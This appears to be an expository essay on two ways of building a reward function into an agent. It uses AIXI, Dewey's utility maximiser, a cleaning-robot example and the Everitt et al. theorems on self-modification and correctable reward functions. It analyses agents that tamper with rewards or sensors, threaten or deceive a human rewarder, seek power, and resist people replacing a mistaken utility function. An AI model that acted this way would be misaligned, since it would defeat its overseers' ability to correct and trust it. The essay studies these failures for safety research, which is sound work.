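# Maximising received reward and planning over predicted observations: two ways to build a reward function into an agent

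## The two uses of a reward function in an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. The rule or program that produces the reward is the reward function. Designers use it to express a task. For example, a robot might get one point for every can it collects, and a chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

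An engineer can use the same reward function in an agent in two ways. In the first, the function scores what the agent has just observed, the agent receives that score as a signal, and it plans to receive high scores. In the second, the agent predicts the results of its possible actions, applies the function to those predictions, and takes the action with the best predicted result. The two designs usually behave alike, because the ordinary way to receive a high score is to bring about whatever the function scores highly. They behave differently when the agent can alter the function, its own sensors, or the people who supervise it.

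### Action, observation and reward

In the standard picture, the agent takes an action at each time step, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns an observation and a reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a version in which each action may depend on everything the agent and environment have exchanged so far. The history is the sequence of actions and observations up to a given time.

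An observation is what the agent's sensors receive at one step. The state is how the world is at that step, whether or not the agent can observe it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it, and an image of a door could come from many places. If observations reveal the whole state, the mathematical model of the task is called a Markov decision process (MDP). Otherwise, the agent has to maintain an estimate of the state, called its belief, and update it with each new observation.

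The source of the reward is less obvious. *Reinforcement Learning* describes it in two ways. In its opening diagram, the agent computes the reward internally by comparing its own estimate of the situation with a goal, while in its definition of an MDP, the environment sends the reward. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter. Textbooks usually count the reward computation as part of the environment, even when it runs inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

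But that is an assumption about the hardware, and it can be false. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the reward function is typically "a computer program running on a nearby computer", and a capable agent might reach that computer. They therefore distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the received reward, which is the number that reaches the agent, whatever produced it.

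### What an agent may contain

Every agent has a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on the information available to it. The policy may be a lookup table, a neural network that responds immediately, or a long computation.

Many agents also have a value function. Reward measures how things are going now, and the value function estimates how they will go. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the value of a state as the reward that the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. The usual formula adds up future rewards with a discount:

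$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the value is the expected $G_t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and about 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner. A state can give no reward now and still have a high value because it leads to states that give high rewards.

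A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will follow from its actions, and a planner is the part that compares the predicted futures and picks an action. At the moment of decision, the planner starts from the present situation, runs candidate sequences of actions through the world model, scores each predicted future, and picks the first action of the best sequence. The agent takes that action, observes what happens, and plans again. The work of an exhaustive search grows as $(S \times A)^d$, where $S$ is the number of possible states, $A$ is the number of possible actions, and $d$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. This soon becomes impractical, so planners stop at some depth and use the value function to estimate the rest.

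The two uses of a reward function differ in where the planner's scores come from. In the first, the world model predicts the reward the agent will receive along with the next state. In the second, the world model predicts only states or observations, and the planner applies a separate reward function to them. *Reinforcement Learning* describes this separation as a practical advantage, because engineers can train a world model on data that contain no rewards and later use it to pursue any reward function they like.

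Many agents, called model-free, have no explicit world model or planner and learn what to do directly from experience. The label describes an agent's design and doesn't reliably indicate what the agent has learned in training. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes reports of model-free agents that developed what look like internal representations of the world.

### Three roles for one function

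With these parts in hand, it is possible to separate three things a reward function may be doing.

In a received-reward planner, the reward function scores what the agent has observed, and the agent picks the action it expects will lead it to receive the most reward. The agent therefore has to predict the function's future output and can try to influence it, much as a salesperson might with a bonus.

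A current-function planner scores predicted futures with the reward function it has now. The reward that its reward program will output later affects those scores only if the current function assigns value to that output.

The reward function may also do no more than supply a training signal. During training, each reward adjusts the agent's internal parameters, and actions that led to high reward become more likely. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method for training value functions, shows how little this requires. Write $V(s)$ for the estimated value of situation $s$, and $s'$ for the situation that follows it. After each step the method computes an error,

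$$\delta = [r + V(s')] - V(s),$$

and moves $V(s)$ in the direction of that error. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. If the cheese yields a reward of 1 and the mouse expected nothing, the error is 1, and the value of the sound goes up. Next time the sound will draw the mouse on. Nothing in the procedure requires the mouse to have any notion of reward, let alone a plan to obtain it.

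An agent trained in this way may contain neither planning rule, either because it has no planner or because its planner scores futures with something else. The essay *Reward Function Design* describes the second possibility in actor-critic agents, which learn a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic). When such an agent considers an elaborate plan, it scores the plan with the learned value function. The reward function is used only after the agent has carried the plan out, to correct the value function. The two functions usually roughly agree, because training pushes the value function towards the reward function, but they can differ in unfamiliar situations. The essay gives the example that many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts, although the brain's reward system would score the drug very well if they took it.

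So the statement "the agent optimises reward" is ambiguous. It may mean that the agent plans to receive reward, that it plans for outcomes its present reward function scores highly, or only that someone trained it with reward. The last meaning does not imply the first, because the training procedure alone does not establish what the agent plans for.

The textbook formalism does little to prevent the slide. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, and no standard model of an agent. A definition of the task tells a designer which behaviour counts as best. It leaves open what computation produces the behaviour. The same paper discusses the reward hypothesis, a much-cited principle on which every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of "a received scalar signal". The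 word "received" suggests a received-reward planner, but the debate over the hypothesis has mostly concerned a different matter, namely which preferences a single number can represent. (The preferences have to satisfy five axioms. One of them requires a definite ranking of every pair of outcomes, which rules out goals that treat some goods as incomparable.)

de Font-Reaulx traces the confusion to two demands that people make of reward at once. It should be a simple signal from which an agent can learn, and it should be the thing the agent is ultimately after. Standard reinforcement learning has one number meet both demands. De Font-Reaulx's own proposal, which is about minds in general, pulls them apart: the signal is evidence about what has value, in the way that light on the retina is evidence about distance, and a reward that someone has manufactured is then something like an optical illusion.

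### A cleaning robot with three plans

Suppose that a robot has the task of cleaning a floor. Its reward function is a short program that reads the image from the robot's camera and outputs 10 if the image shows a clean floor and 0 if it shows a dirty one. A separate part of the robot subtracts the effort that a plan costs, so nothing the robot does to the program can change that subtraction. The floor is dirty now, and the robot has three plans to choose from:

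- clean the floor, at an effort of 2;
- put a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera, at an effort of 1;
- rewrite the program so that it always outputs 100, also at an effort of 1.

Assume the robot's world model is accurate, so the robot can predict that the picture would leave the floor dirty and that the rewritten program would output 100 whatever the camera showed. The table gives each plan's score under three planners.

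| How the planner scores a plan | Clean | Picture | Rewrite | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward it expects to receive | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 100 − 1 = 99 | Rewrite |
| By applying the present program to the predicted camera image | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Picture |
| By applying the same standard to the predicted floor | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Clean |

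The received-reward planner chooses to rewrite the program, which scores far higher than its other options. Its prediction is correct, because it really will receive 99 points. The planner that applies the present program to predicted images also foresees the 99 points, but doesn't count them when it scores the plan. After the rewrite the camera would still show a dirty floor, which the present program gives 0, so the plan scores −1. This planner still chooses the picture, because the present program evaluates images and the image would be perfect. Only the planner that scores the predicted floor chooses to mop.

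All three robots know the same facts, but they differ in two separate design choices. The first is whether the function the robot has now or whatever program will be running by then evaluates the future. The second is whether that function evaluates the camera image or the floor.

A combination missing from the table shows that the choices are separate. Suppose the robot has a sensor that no picture can fool, so that the program reads the true condition of the floor, and the robot plans to receive the highest score. Cleaning then earns 8 and the picture earns −1, but the rewrite still earns 99, so the robot chooses the rewrite. The better input protects only against the picture, while a planner that sticks to its present program is protected only against the rewrite.

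The two bad plans are examples of the two kinds of reward tampering that Everitt and colleagues distinguish. Rewriting the program is function tampering, which also includes interfering with the human feedback that trains or updates a reward function. Holding up the picture is input tampering, which falsifies the information the function receives. Older writing often calls either one "wireheading", after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Neither category includes exploiting a badly written rule while leaving the function and its input alone. If the function counted a floor as clean once no dirt was visible, sweeping the dirt under a rug for an effort of 1 would score 9 in every row of the table.

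*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies agents by what they assign utility to. Some value states of the environment, some value observations, and some value their own internal states, such as an agent that cares only about being happy. The last row of the table belongs with the agents that value environment states, and the middle row with those that value observations. Scoring the floor is harder than it looks in the table, because a robot can access the floor only through its sensors and its world model. A later section covers remedies.

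Earlier discussions often changed both choices at once. *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010) imagines an agent with a function that calculates the utility of the universe from the agent's current knowledge. The agent can either give itself a false belief that things are splendid or bring about something moderately good. If it maximises what its function will return later, it picks the false belief. JGWeissman proposes applying the present calculation to the expected results of each option instead, which leads the agent to pick the real improvement. In the robot's terms, this moves from the top row to the bottom one and skips the planner in between, which keeps its present function but still ends up looking at a picture.

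The table does not include a robot that learned to clean by trial and error and has no planner. Suppose its training used the same net scores, and it had cleaned the floor in every training run where it did well. The 8 points would have strengthened cleaning, and the robot may well keep cleaning even with a picture of a spotless floor within reach. If it had come across the picture during training, the 9 points would have strengthened using the picture instead.

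## Planning to receive reward and planning with the present scoring function

### The rule for AIXI

The rule for AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the most exact statement of received-reward planning. AIXI can't be built because no program can carry out its rule exactly. Theorists study it as a limiting case of an agent that can learn any environment a computer program could produce and plans as well as its knowledge allows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, which is the total reward an agent can expect across all computable environments and tasks, with simpler ones weighted more heavily.

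Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule in one line. In slightly different notation, it is:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big( \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i \Big) \Big( \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)} \Big)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the observation and the reward $r_i$ that reach the agent at step $i$. The rule is easier to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment. Given the agent's actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, it prints an observation and a reward for every step, and $Q$ is the set of programs that print exactly $x_1$ to $x_m$. The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, halves with every extra bit, so simple explanations of the world count for most. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches everything the agent has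 already seen, and AIXI learns by excluding the rest.

The first bracket adds up the rewards from the present step, $k$, to the last step of the agent's life, $m$. Maxima and sums alternate to the left of it. The agent assumes it will take the best action at each of its own moves and averages over the environment's possible replies, much as a chess program searches through moves and replies. It then takes the action with the highest average total and plans again.

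Suppose that only two programs, of 100 and 101 bits, fit the agent's experience so far. The shorter one has twice the weight, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Both predict a total reward of 10 if the agent does its job. If the agent tries to seize the device that issues the rewards, the shorter program predicts that it will fail and get nothing, while the longer one predicts a total of 100. The expected total from trying to seize the device is about 33, so AIXI tries, even though it assigns failure twice the probability of success.

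The formula contains no reward function. The number $r_k$ comes in from outside with the observation, and AIXI has to predict it like everything else. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, describes a human called Bob who rewards AIXI by pressing a button. A good enough model of that world includes Bob and the button, so the agent can work out that threatening Bob, deceiving him or getting somebody else to press the button would also raise the rewards. Heinisch compares the rewards to bars on a screen. AIXI's goal is to make the bars as high as possible, regardless of what they were supposed to measure.

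Hutter's own guesses about this were mixed. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, rewarded partly for the condition of its battery and body and partly by a teacher. Hutter answered "Likely no" to the question of whether it would hack its reward system, as a person might take drugs, because death would cut off its long-term reward. But Hutter also listed manipulating or threatening the teacher to get more reward among its likely behaviours. The guess about hacking assumes the hack would be fatal. An agent that plans over its whole life would look for a hack it could survive, and nothing in the formula makes it prefer rewards that it has earned.

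### Dewey's replacement

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, took the problem to lie in the goal itself. An agent like AIXI can rank futures only by the rewards they contain. While the agent is weak, doing what people want is usually its best way to get rewards, so it looks as if it shares their goals. But those goals are only a means for it, and they stop being useful once the agent is capable enough to take over the source of the rewards. Dewey concluded that highly capable agents of this kind would "often work at cross-purposes to us". (This is an argument about agents that plan for received reward. Whether reinforcement learning actually produces such agents is a separate dispute, which a later section takes up.)

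Dewey's alternative changes one term. Let $h_{<k}$ be the history before step $k$, and let $h$ be a complete history, up to step $m$, that the agent thinks might follow if it now takes action $a$. Let $P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)$ be the probability that it gives to $h$. A received-reward planner chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\,[r_k + \dots + r_m],$$

and Dewey's agent chooses

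$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\,U(h).$$

$U$ is a utility function that takes a whole history, including actions, and returns a number. Before it acts, the agent uses its current $U$ to compute $U(h)$ for each future it considers, so the environment doesn't need to send rewards. Dewey called this agent an observation-utility maximiser. It is a current-function planner whose function takes histories as input.

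Such an agent has no motive to rewrite $U$, for the same reason that the cleaning robot gained nothing from a rewrite when it scored its plans with its present program. A rewrite can also stop the agent from doing its future work. Suppose that a robot's $U$ counts the cans it collects, and that it expects to collect 50 if it leaves $U$ alone. If it replaced $U$ with a function that always returns a million, it would have no reason to pick up cans and would perhaps collect 3 more by accident. The robot scores that future with its present $U$, which gives 3 rather than 50, so it keeps $U$. The argument fails only if $U$ assigns value to the rewrite or the rewrite leads to more cans.

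A commenter on Heinisch's essay objected that no change to the equations could help, because any physical machine must contain some measure that regulates its choices, and such a machine will always choose to change the measure. The objection confuses two numbers. The robot picks the plan with the highest score, but it computes those scores by applying its current $U$ to imagined futures. The score that its hardware would print tomorrow is a different number, and the robot doesn't choose plans in order to raise it. The commenter could fairly have said that lacking a motive to change $U$ provides only limited safety, since a hardware fault or another person can still change it.

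Replacing the sum of rewards with $U$ also adds mathematical requirements. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) worked these out for AIXI in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, partly because they think standard AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards the creators gave it. One requirement is that $U$ be continuous, which roughly means that events very far in the future can change it only very slightly. Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. In their example of what can go wrong without continuity, an agent can press a button, and the first press gives a utility of $1 - 1/t$ if it comes at step $t$. Pressing at step 2 gives 0.5 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing, so no policy is best. Discounting is the usual way to make $U$ continuous. With per-step utilities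 between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps can change the total by at most about 0.05, out of a maximum of 10.

With a general $U$, the designer must also decide what a history is worth if it breaks off. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output after a while, which theorists often interpret as the agent's death. A sum of rewards values these histories by default, since a dead agent collects nothing further. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with a safe action that pays 1 and a risky action that pays 2 but ends everything with probability 1/2. If each step counts half as much as the one before, starting at one half, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. A $U$ that put a higher value on interrupted histories could reverse the choice. Wyeth and Hutter's alternative to the death interpretation is to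 treat the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next, and to assume the worst.

### Using a function and mentioning it

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, describes the difference between the two rules as the difference between using a function and mentioning it. Philosophers draw this distinction for words. "Paris is in France" uses the word "Paris", and "'Paris' has five letters" mentions it. A received-reward planner aims for a high output from "the function in the reward box", whichever function fits that description at the time. If someone swaps the function, the planner then aims for a high output from the new one. A current-function planner applies its present function to possible futures, and treats a swap of the function in the box like any other event in those futures.

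Demski calls the agent's incentive to change the box the easy problem of wireheading. Moving the box inside the planner removes this incentive. Other remedies, such as punishing the agent for tampering or giving it the false belief that tampering is impossible, leave the incentive in place, so the agent might find a way to tamper that the designers hadn't thought of.

The hard problem arises when nobody can write the scoring function directly. If the goal is to satisfy a person, the function has to refer to what that person wants, and a planner can influence what people want. It may be easier to talk someone into wanting very little than to provide what they want now. A planner that does this hasn't tampered with its own function, which still scores "the person is satisfied" highly. The problem is how that phrase refers to the person, since changing what they want can make it true. Demski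 doubts that any single design change solves the hard problem as neatly as current-function planning solves the easy one. A later section covers agents that have to learn their function from people.

Even a function that a designer can define exactly may lead to the hard problem if the agent can't compute it. Demski's example is an agent whose goal is to do whatever an idealised human society would decide on after long deliberation. The agent can't simulate such a society, so it has to estimate what the society would decide. Suppose it works out that the society would run a simulation of the real world, with a copy of the agent inside, and that the copy could break out and take control of the deliberations. The copy makes the same decisions as the agent, so by choosing what to do, the agent partly chooses the standard for judging its actions, and it can choose one that is easy to meet. Demski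 suggests that the agent should ignore any influence its actions have on its own estimate of the function, and act as if it could affect only the real world.

### Which function scores the future, and which policy acts in it

In the argument for Dewey's rule, the can-collecting robot kept $U$ because it foresaw that it would stop collecting cans after the rewrite. But a planner could score futures with its present function and still fail to foresee how a rewrite would change its behaviour.

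*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats these separately. In its model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. In a parallel version, the agent chooses its next policy directly. The agent can make any change to itself at any time. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but it makes a reassuring result stronger, because an agent that leaves its goals alone when it could change anything has even less opportunity to go wrong when its powers are limited.

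At each step the agent's utility function gives a number between 0 and 1, and the agent adds these up with a discount $\gamma$. Write $u_t$ for the function that the agent has at the present step $t$, $u_{k+1}$ for the one it will have chosen by the end of step $k$, and $h_k$ for the history up to then. The subscript on the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ marks the policy that the agent expects to choose its later actions, either its present one or whichever successor is in place by then. The paper defines three agents:

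$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Realistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{successor}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

| Agent | Utility function that scores a future step | Policy that the agent expects to act there | Incentive to change itself | Main danger |
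|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | The present one (the successor gives the same result) | Strong | Lives on only to enjoy its new function |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | None either way | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The successor | Against any harmful change | Resists correction |

The hedonistic agent is a received-reward planner whose reward function is inside it, whereas AIXI's rewards come from the environment. The ignorant and realistic agents are both current-function planners. AIXI sees itself the way the ignorant agent does. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and never expects anything in the game to rewrite the player. Giving AIXI a utility function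 and changing nothing else produces an ignorant agent.

A small game from the discussion of Heinisch's essay separates the three. An agent acts twice and chooses A or B each time. Between the two choices a program changes the agent's utility function, whatever the agent does. These are the scores for each pair of actions:

| Actions | Score by the original function | Score by the new function |
|---|---|---|
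| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

The ignorant agent plays A because it assumes that it will play A again and get the 10 in the first row. By the second step it has the new function, so it plays B and scores −1 by the original one. The hedonistic agent also starts with A, because it expects to have the new function, which gives 10 to A followed by B. The realistic agent judges by the original function but knows that its successor will use the new one and play B whichever action comes first. It therefore can't get the 10 for playing A twice, and it opens with B, which scores 1 rather than −1.

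The realistic combination was not obvious to everyone who worked on the question. Heinisch compared an agent much like the ignorant one, an agent much like the hedonistic one, and an agent that judges everything by the last function it will ever have. Heinisch preferred the second and asked readers to find its flaws. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's Simpleton Gambit exposes a serious one. In this test, someone offers the agent maximal utility for ever if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same action. Heinisch's preferred agent accepts whenever the later utility outweighs the immediate loss. A commenter then proposed an agent that scores the future with its present function while correctly predicting its own later choices, and this agent turns the offer down. Everitt and colleagues note that Orseau and Ring, and separately Bill Hibbard, had discussed equivalent definitions.

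### Three theorems and a chess player

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their results with a chess program. It types its moves into a text interface, which returns a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and on who has won. The program's utility function, $u_1$, is the latest reward. The designers hope it will apply its intelligence to chess. But the interface has a bug, and the program learns that typing a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

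Theorem 14 concerns the hedonistic version of this agent. It states that a policy of always choosing the constant function 1 is optimal, whatever else the agent does in the world. The proof is short. No step can score more than 1, and this policy scores 1 at every step, so its total is

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

the highest total that any policy could have. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that is 10. If honest chess earned an average of 0.6 per step, it would be worth 6, so the program types the command. Foresight doesn't help: the result still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its successor will behave, because the successor's function will score everything at 1 anyway. What the agent does next is less certain. It may not care whether anyone switches it off. In the worst case it cares about nothing except surviving to go on collecting its 1s, and people could find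 it hard to stop.

Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If two policies make the same moves in the world but differ in one self-modification, the agent gives them exactly the same value, because it assumes that its present policy will pick all its later moves in either case. It therefore has no reason to type the command or to avoid it, and if a move is tied for best with the same move plus the command, it may choose either. The paper mentions a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. An ignorant rover would count the time lost or the dent in the wheel, but not the effect of the damaged computer on its later decisions.

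The idea behind the third result is older. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still working towards it. Hibbard proved a version of this in 2012, and Everitt and colleagues wanted to know exactly when the argument works.

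Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic formula, then every later policy it actually adopts will choose actions that are also optimal by the first function, $u_1$. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent's policy is optimal so far, and it considers a successor that would make a mistake, by the standard of $u_1$, after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, the mistake lowers the expected value of choosing that successor. Some other successor without the flaw scores strictly higher, so the agent doesn't choose the flawed one. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

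The realistic chess program does not type the command. If it gave itself a constant utility of 1, its successor would have no reason to choose good moves, or even legal ones. Suppose such play would earn 0.1 per step. Under $u_1$, typing the command is then worth about 1 in total, while continuing to play is worth 6.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological". They measure performance by expected $u_1$-utility with the effects of self-modification included, which is what a realistic agent maximises. Hibbard had shown that an optimal agent that never modifies itself exists if the agent changes only when the change is a strict improvement. An ignorant agent can satisfy that condition too. Theorem 16 goes further and covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. The agent can still change itself in harmless ways, such as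 switching to a faster program that makes the same moves.

### How far the protection reaches

Everitt and colleagues say in a note that their result doesn't rule out tampering with the source of the reward. In the chess example, $u_1$ is the reward that arrives from the chess server. Suppose the chess program finds a way into the server and changes the scoring program there, so that the server sends 1 after every move. Under $u_1$, this plan is worth 10 and honest play is worth 6, so the realistic agent chooses to tamper. It keeps $u_1$ intact throughout, since $u_1$ is what makes the plan attractive.

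The designers considered the program on the server to be the reward function, so in their view the agent has tampered with it. In the paper's model, however, the server is part of the world, and the agent has only changed an input to its utility function. The theorem protects whatever function the designers have put inside the agent. If that function adds up the numbers that come in, the agent plans to receive reward much as AIXI does. The protection is useful only if the function describes something the designers care about, such as legal wins at chess. Even then, the agent might falsify the description of the board. Theorists study this problem with an imaginary device called the delusion box, and it concerns the choice between scoring observations and scoring the world.

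Theorem 16 also assumes modification independence: neither the utility functions nor the agent's predictions about the world may depend on changes the agent has made to itself. For utility functions this is almost a convenience, because designers don't have to write a penalty for self-modification, which would be difficult without also penalising useful changes. The assumption is more restrictive for predictions, because the world must respond only to the agent's outward actions and never to its code. For example, a sponsor who can read the chess program's code might offer it a much faster computer if it rewrites itself to care a little about playing beautifully. The sponsor's response depends on the rewrite, so the theorem doesn't apply. The program may well accept if the faster computer would help it win enough extra games. Afterwards it would sometimes pass up a win for a pretty move,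 which is a mistake according to $u_1$.

The guarantee covers only the path that the agent takes. A successor might contain instructions to play terribly in positions that its own choices will never lead to. Those instructions don't lower its score under $u_1$, so the agent has no reason to remove them. Everitt and colleagues think that this should never affect what the agent does. That seems right within the model, where nobody but the agent can change the agent. It is less reassuring for a machine that engineers, faults or intruders could put in a position it would never have chosen.

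The paper assumes that its realistic agent knows the consequences of each change it could make, including what its successor will do. Everitt and colleagues name this as the assumption they would most like to relax. Predicting a successor can be difficult. An exact copy of AIXI, for example, is never among AIXI's hypotheses about the world, because AIXI's rule is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct fix, an agent that predicts its own actions along with its observations, as if one process produced both. They proved that this predictor can fail even in a trivial environment where every action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action, because for some sequences of actions it never settles on that rule. However, an adversary chooses those sequences, and the agent might never produce them itself. The predictor does learn deterministic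 environments after a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Other proposals give the agent explicit uncertainty about its own policy, or special hypothetical machinery that lets agents of this type model one another.

A more basic limit applies to the whole idea of maximising a function of histories. Any agent whatsoever fits that description. Take any policy $\pi$, and define a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one that $\pi$ would have chosen and 0 otherwise:

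$$u^{\pi}(h_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_{<t}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ maximises this function perfectly. Dewey gave this construction in 2011 and concluded that observation-utility maximisers, as a class, have no characteristic behaviour. The class includes a robot that spins in circles and, as Heinisch points out, AIXI, for which $U$ is the sum of the rewards in the history. We therefore can't predict anything about what an agent will do from the fact that its behaviour maximises some $U$. The argument against rewriting depends on how the agent works. The agent must store a particular function, predict the results of its plans, including the effects on itself, and use the stored function to compare the plans.

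The function also has to be a good one. Heinisch thought that choosing a utility function was strictly harder than arranging rewards, because the designer has to specify it in advance, and strictly safer for the same reasons. It is harder, but the safety claim holds only for the best available function, since a designer can always fall back on the sum of rewards, and not for every function a designer might write. Suppose that an error in $u_1$ gives the chess program the highest score for positions where its opponent has run out of time, and it learns to stall. A realistic agent will keep the error every time it rewrites its code. It may also drop useful habits that $u_1$ gives no credit for, such as trying unfamiliar moves in order to learn. If its designers notice the error and try to replace $u_1$, the agent will use $u_1$ to score that change too, and will have a reason to stop them.

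## When the scoring function can be changed or corrected

Designers sometimes have to replace an agent's reward function because they specified it badly or now want something else. They therefore have to decide how a current-function planner should plan for a possible change to its function. The 2016 theorems covered agents that could modify themselves but that nobody else could change. Everitt and colleagues later studied reward functions that a user can also update, and worked out which planners would protect a mistaken function and which would let people correct it.

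### Paths from an action to a reward

Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to increase, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws about a dozen AI designs this way so that readers can compare what each agent would control, know and aim for.

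The diagrams help to identify an agent's motives. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a chain doesn't prove that the agent has a motive to influence the thing, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. If every chain from the thing to a reward passes through a later decision of the agent's own, the agent can gain only by making the thing more informative. For instance, a driver gains nothing by pushing the needle of the fuel gauge to "full", but does gain by repairing a gauge that sticks.

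Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$, $A_t$ the agent's action, and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at that step. The received reward is then $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. An action at step 1 can raise the reward at step 2 along two chains. It can change the world ($A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$), which is how the designers want the agent to earn its reward, or it can change the function ($A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$), which is function tampering. A received-reward planner at step $k$ maximises the expected value of

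$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

and a current-function planner maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Only one subscript differs. The function $\Theta_k$ is already in place when the agent acts at step $k$, so no arrow leads from the action to it. The agent would do better if $\Theta_k$ assigned higher scores, but it can't change $\Theta_k$.

However, a longer chain may remain: $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. If the agent changes $\Theta_2$, its later self may choose a different action, which changes the world that the present function will score. Whether this chain affects the agent's plans depends on how it predicts its own later choices.

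### Two ways to plan for a changed function

The previous section distinguished an ignorant agent, which expects its present policy to choose all its later actions, from a realistic one, which expects its successor to choose them. Everitt and colleagues now call them TI-ignoring and TI-considering, where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency of an agent whose function changes to undo its own earlier work. Their pseudo-code makes the difference concrete. In simplified form, the ignorant planner does this:

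```
at step t, with present function θ:
  for each policy π:
    predict the states that follow if π chooses every action
    V(π) = expected sum of R(state; θ) over steps t+1 to m
  take the first action of the policy with the highest V
```

This planner never predicts what its reward function will be. The realistic planner has to, and it works backwards from the last step:

```
for k = m, m−1, ..., t:
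  for every state s, function θ and action a possible at step k:
    predict the states and functions that follow a,
      using the choices already worked out for steps k+1 to m
    Q(k, s, θ, a) = expected sum of R(state; θ) over steps k+1 to m
  choice(k, s, θ) = the action with the highest Q
take choice(t, present state, present function)
```

The inner loop runs over every scoring function the agent might have by then. Suppose an agent whose function favours rocks is deciding whether to let a user change it to one that favours diamonds. The agent looks up what it would choose at later steps with the diamond function, predicts the resulting world, and scores that world with its current function. The score is low, so it avoids the user. The ignorant planner assumes it will keep collecting rocks whatever the user does, so it has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out.

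Everitt and colleagues derive these results from three assumptions, each of which removes certain arrows from the diagram:

- The function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- The function is uninformative, meaning that knowing which function the agent has doesn't help to predict what the world will do.
- The function is state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world and takes no account of which function the agent has at the time.

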